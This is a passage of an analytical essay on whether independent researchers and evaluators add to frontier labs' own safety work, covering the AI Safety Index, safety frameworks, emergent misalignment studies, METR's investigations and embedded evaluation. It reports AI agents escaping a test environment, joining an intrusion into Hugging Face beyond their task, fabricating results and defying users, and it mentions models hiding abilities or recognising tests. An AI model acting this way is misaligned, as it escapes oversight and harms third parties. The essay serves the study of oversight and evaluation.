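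Gan also asks whether the extra compute for safety should come from capability research instead of from customers. He assumes that halving the compute for capability research would slow it by only about 29%, because of diminishing returns. On that assumption, a lab that raised safety from 6% to a third of its research compute would slow its capability research by about 16%. That slowdown would be modest if all the labs accepted it together, but a serious handicap for one lab acting alone in a close race.

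### The AI Safety Index

Spending measures only what the labs put into safety. The most thorough public attempt to judge how ready they are is the AI Safety Index, for which the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026. The evidence came from company documents, research papers, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, and it covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company in the areas they knew, against fixed standards rather than against the other companies, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0. The table leaves out existential safety and two other areas.

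| Lab | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

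The lowest grades are partly due to companies not sharing information. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, and the institute admits it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. The top three companies disclose much more, so their grades are better evidence of their practices.

The reviewers aren't neutral either. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers are known for their worries about advanced AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. A less worried panel might have given some companies Bs instead of Cs. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, and argued that outside scrutiny of open models is itself a safeguard.

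The specific findings depend less on the reviewers' outlook. Anthropic retreated from its promise to pause, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges. None of the nine companies had run trials to measure how much the models under review would help a person do serious harm. OpenAI said outside testers had finished their work only after its staff were already using the model widely. Testing that late leaves a gap because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they escaped from a test environment.

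The reviewers also looked at who can stop a dangerous project. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release against executives' wishes. OpenAI also told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify anyone outside the company if a model exceeded the level of risk it considers unacceptable.

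All of this describes the labs as they were in June. Since then, OpenAI has shelved a model, and Anthropic has delayed a training run and moved staff to safety work. These steps would presumably count in their favour.

### The safety frameworks as plans

For most of the leading labs, the closest thing to a public plan is a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to *All the labs AI safety plans*, the frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had in 2025 were similar. Each company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, mainly in biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research, and to put safeguards in place before releasing a model with those abilities. All three paid more attention to people misusing AI than to AI acting against its developers' intentions. Google DeepMind said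 its adoption of the measures might depend on other organisations adopting similar ones.

Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer wrote the MIRI critique of these policies in 2025, speaking for themselves rather than for the institute. They compare building advanced AI to crossing a minefield. A good plan would avoid the mines that people can detect, improve the detectors, and allow for mines that nobody can detect yet. They think the policies try to avoid the detectable mines, do less to improve the detectors, and do almost nothing to allow for the mines nobody can detect yet.

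Collman and his colleagues use persuasion as their main example. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous, but left it out of its commitments because it was "not yet sufficiently understood". They reply that a poorly understood danger calls for a wide estimate of the risk, and that leaving it out amounts to treating the risk as small. Similarly, they argue that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing the test doesn't rule the ability out, because the model may do better with more training or a cleverer user, or may be hiding what it can do.

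None of the five frameworks studied explained how the company would estimate the total risk from its work, or how much risk it would accept. NASA often publishes both its estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. Critics expect labs to resist doing the same, because honest estimates might frighten investors and bring in regulators. A lab could fairly answer that any number would be a guess, but without one, outsiders can't tell what the company means by "acceptable" risk or whether it has changed its mind.

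The labs were more confident in their answers to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind said its framework was fully in operation, Anthropic and Meta said theirs were substantially in operation, and OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. OpenAI and Meta said they had published plans for keeping human-level AI safe and under control. Anthropic and Z.ai said they had internal plans, and Z.ai said it hadn't published its own because the field was changing fast and much was still uncertain. These answers don't meet the critics' objection that the frameworks leave things out, because a company can fully carry out an incomplete plan.

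Anthropic has since gone further. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether its models have serious faults that its tests have missed. Anthropic judges severe and pervasive faults of this kind "very unlikely", and rates it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe if the models had such faults. The report also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This is much closer to what Collman and his colleagues asked for, although Anthropic is still assessing itself.

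The company has also met some of its goals. In February it gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to at least match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. This is solid progress on misuse, a danger the company already understands fairly well.

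Such progress is more reassuring if the remaining problems are easier to solve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says Anthropic has a relatively strong safety culture but still considers it inadequate. He thinks the company could handle the problems if they mainly require competent operations and people who care about the outcome, but that the outlook is "rather grim for everyone" if they require much more.

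## What outside researchers and evaluators add

The objection's fourth premise is that outside work adds nothing if the labs act adequately. Outsiders could add something either by doing research the labs would not have done or by checking the labs' claims about themselves. The evidence for these two contributions differs a good deal, because a company can be excellent at research and still judge its own safety poorly.

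### Whether outside research duplicates the labs' work

The weak version of the objection, that outside work adds too little to be worth the effort, is most convincing when applied to research. The labs have the newest models months before anyone else, far more computing power than a university, and many of the field's specialists. An academic may spend a year on a problem that a lab has already solved without publishing the answer, or may study an old model with faults that newer ones don't have. Even outsiders who get access often depend on a lab's resources. When METR investigated an incident at OpenAI this summer, its researchers used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services for free.

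Emergent misalignment is a good test of this objection because outsiders found it first. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and six colleagues at nonprofits and universities published *Emergent Misalignment*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming, for instance by praising the idea of AI enslaving humans and giving dangerous advice. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The code was just as bad in both cases, so the deception apparently caused the effect.

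OpenAI researchers followed up on the finding within four months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they credited Betley and colleagues with the discovery, reproduced it with other kinds of training, and examined the model's internal activity for a cause. They found patterns associated with badly behaved characters, and showed that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. That November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks could also become misaligned more broadly.

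Betley and colleagues needed little money and no access beyond a training service that OpenAI sold to the public. OpenAI's researchers could then study GPT-4o's internal workings, which outsiders can't see. The labs used a result they didn't already have, which refutes the strong version of the fourth premise.

The discovery of emergent misalignment is less effective against the weak version of the objection. Labs train models on narrow tasks all the time, and one of them might have noticed the effect within a year, in which case outsiders only brought the discovery forward. Emergent misalignment is also a famous success, so it is poor evidence of the value of the average outside paper, which a lab may never use.

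Outsiders have a clearer advantage in research that compares companies. Each lab knows its own incidents best, but it can't see its rivals' records and has little reason to publish its own failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases of agents from the big developers defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results.

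### The investigation at OpenAI

When a company reports on its own failure, readers have to trust its choice of what to look for and what to publish, however good its investigators are. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did this with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. According to Fortune (2026), they released a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report.

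METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which had originally planned a single two-day visit. Their first private report questioned how the company had put together the data it gave them, and their second pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back after each report, and on the last visit it gave them a fuller set of the agents' records.

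They concluded that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack, and documented that some joined despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test they were taking was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own report. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

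However, OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It set the period and the seven questions researchers could address. This scope excluded the company's own inquiry, its planned fixes, earlier incidents during training, and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

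The researchers also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They admit this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would not have faced that trade-off.

Attempts to defeat the labs' own monitoring have produced clearer results. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported new vulnerabilities from a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.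 Both companies have capable security staff, yet one or two visitors still found vulnerabilities in a few weeks. Even the weak version of the objection looks wrong when applied to outsiders with this kind of access. But the visitors needed the labs' permission, which most outside researchers don't have.

### The redacted report on Anthropic

METR had longer at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

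Anthropic had already told the public in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version, which METR was able to read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

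METR's own estimate in November was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report on the subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey, including its sample size.

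The outside evidence added little for people who already believed the labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was unsurprised, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same thing, and Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more only six weeks before. But he also points out that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. An estimate of about two times is more persuasive when it comes from people who expected much less and don't sell models.

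The public can't check this work, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and which findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

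McCandlish has a point, because labs that know more about each other's capabilities may race harder. Evidence about a lab's precautions is less likely to have that effect, and METR had planned to gather some by checking how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR's assessment therefore can't confirm Anthropic's estimate that 6% of its research compute goes to safety work.

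### Evaluators inside the labs

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more permanent role for METR, in which a METR team would have access much like an employee's. This arrangement is known as embedded evaluation. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

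Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on things a test of the model doesn't cover, such as whether the company monitors every place the model runs. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the attack supports it.

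The terms have improved as well. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic removed nothing. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the embedded team can publish its conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require the team to leave out some sensitive findings.

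In September, before the team moved in, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too easy to remove to be an effective check on the company. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees. It refuses cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding, through a RAND programme, to a charity whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges thinks an accountant with connections like these could not legally audit Anthropic.

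The complaint about size is the easiest to answer. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and the monitoring exercises show what one or two people can find in three weeks. But such a small team can't watch everything a company of thousands does. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture has far more staff than METR, but it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a different conflict of interest. Anthropic says nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see.

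Gyges's worry about closeness is harder to answer. During the autumn assessment, one member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It has also contradicted Anthropic in print more than once, which it probably wouldn't have done if its ties had made it unwilling to criticize the company. But outsiders can't see any criticism that METR softened or left out, and the people best able to evaluate a lab will often be people the lab would like to hire.

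Gyges is right about removal. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. METR also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz, who praises Anthropic for allowing the November assessment at all, endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Lawmakers could then see the evidence behind the redactions without depending on Anthropic's goodwill.

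### What the labs say they need

Some of the strongest support for outside oversight comes from inside the labs. Altman called for licensing in 2023, though he later dropped the idea. "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement by lab employees, eventually had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They wanted the US government's help because, they said, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that efforts to reduce the risks may not keep up with development.

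Amodei has made the most detailed proposals. In September he called on every leading lab to admit embedded evaluators, who would report incidents and verify that the lab was keeping its safety commitments. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. In November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training.

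The White House has since obtained a weaker promise from more companies. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. Meta agreed even though Zuckerberg thinks each lab can look after safety by itself.

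Many of the labs' leaders and senior researchers say the labs can't handle the danger alone. If the labs understand the danger well enough for everyone else to leave it to them, they should also know whether they need help.

A defender of the objection can reply that the labs deserve trust as engineers but not as lobbyists. Regulation can help a large company by burdening its smaller rivals. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Altman voiced a similar suspicion in April when asked about Mythos, a model from his competitor Anthropic. He said that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few trustworthy people, as quoted by Hashim in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government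 evals*.

Other critics think the labs are asking for too little. Gyges reads Amodei's September proposal as a request for self-regulation. Societies mostly allow that in entertainment, as with film ratings, but not in technologies whose makers say they threaten human survival. Dave Karpf, a political scientist, also objects to self-regulation by the industry. Sacks was attacking proposed laws and Gyges a voluntary arrangement, but both suspect Anthropic of designing oversight to suit itself.

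That suspicion may be justified, but it doesn't help the objection. A company that shapes public rules for its own benefit could do the same with its safety assessments, since it stands to make a lot of money by deciding that a model is safe enough to release. The engineering is also hard to separate from the politics. Whether Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold is a technical question with commercial consequences, and METR was less sure of the answer than the company was. The signatories' claim that nobody yet has the tools to slow AI development deliberately is also partly technical, and it comes from some of the engineers the defender proposes to trust.

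The labs' testimony has limits. Altman changed his mind about government approval, and Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about whether companies need to coordinate, so someone who trusts "the labs" still has to decide which of them to believe. The labs also mostly ask for evaluators, auditors and government action. Those requests are much weaker evidence about whether the labs need another academic paper, and a researcher choosing between a university and a lab would have to decide on other grounds.
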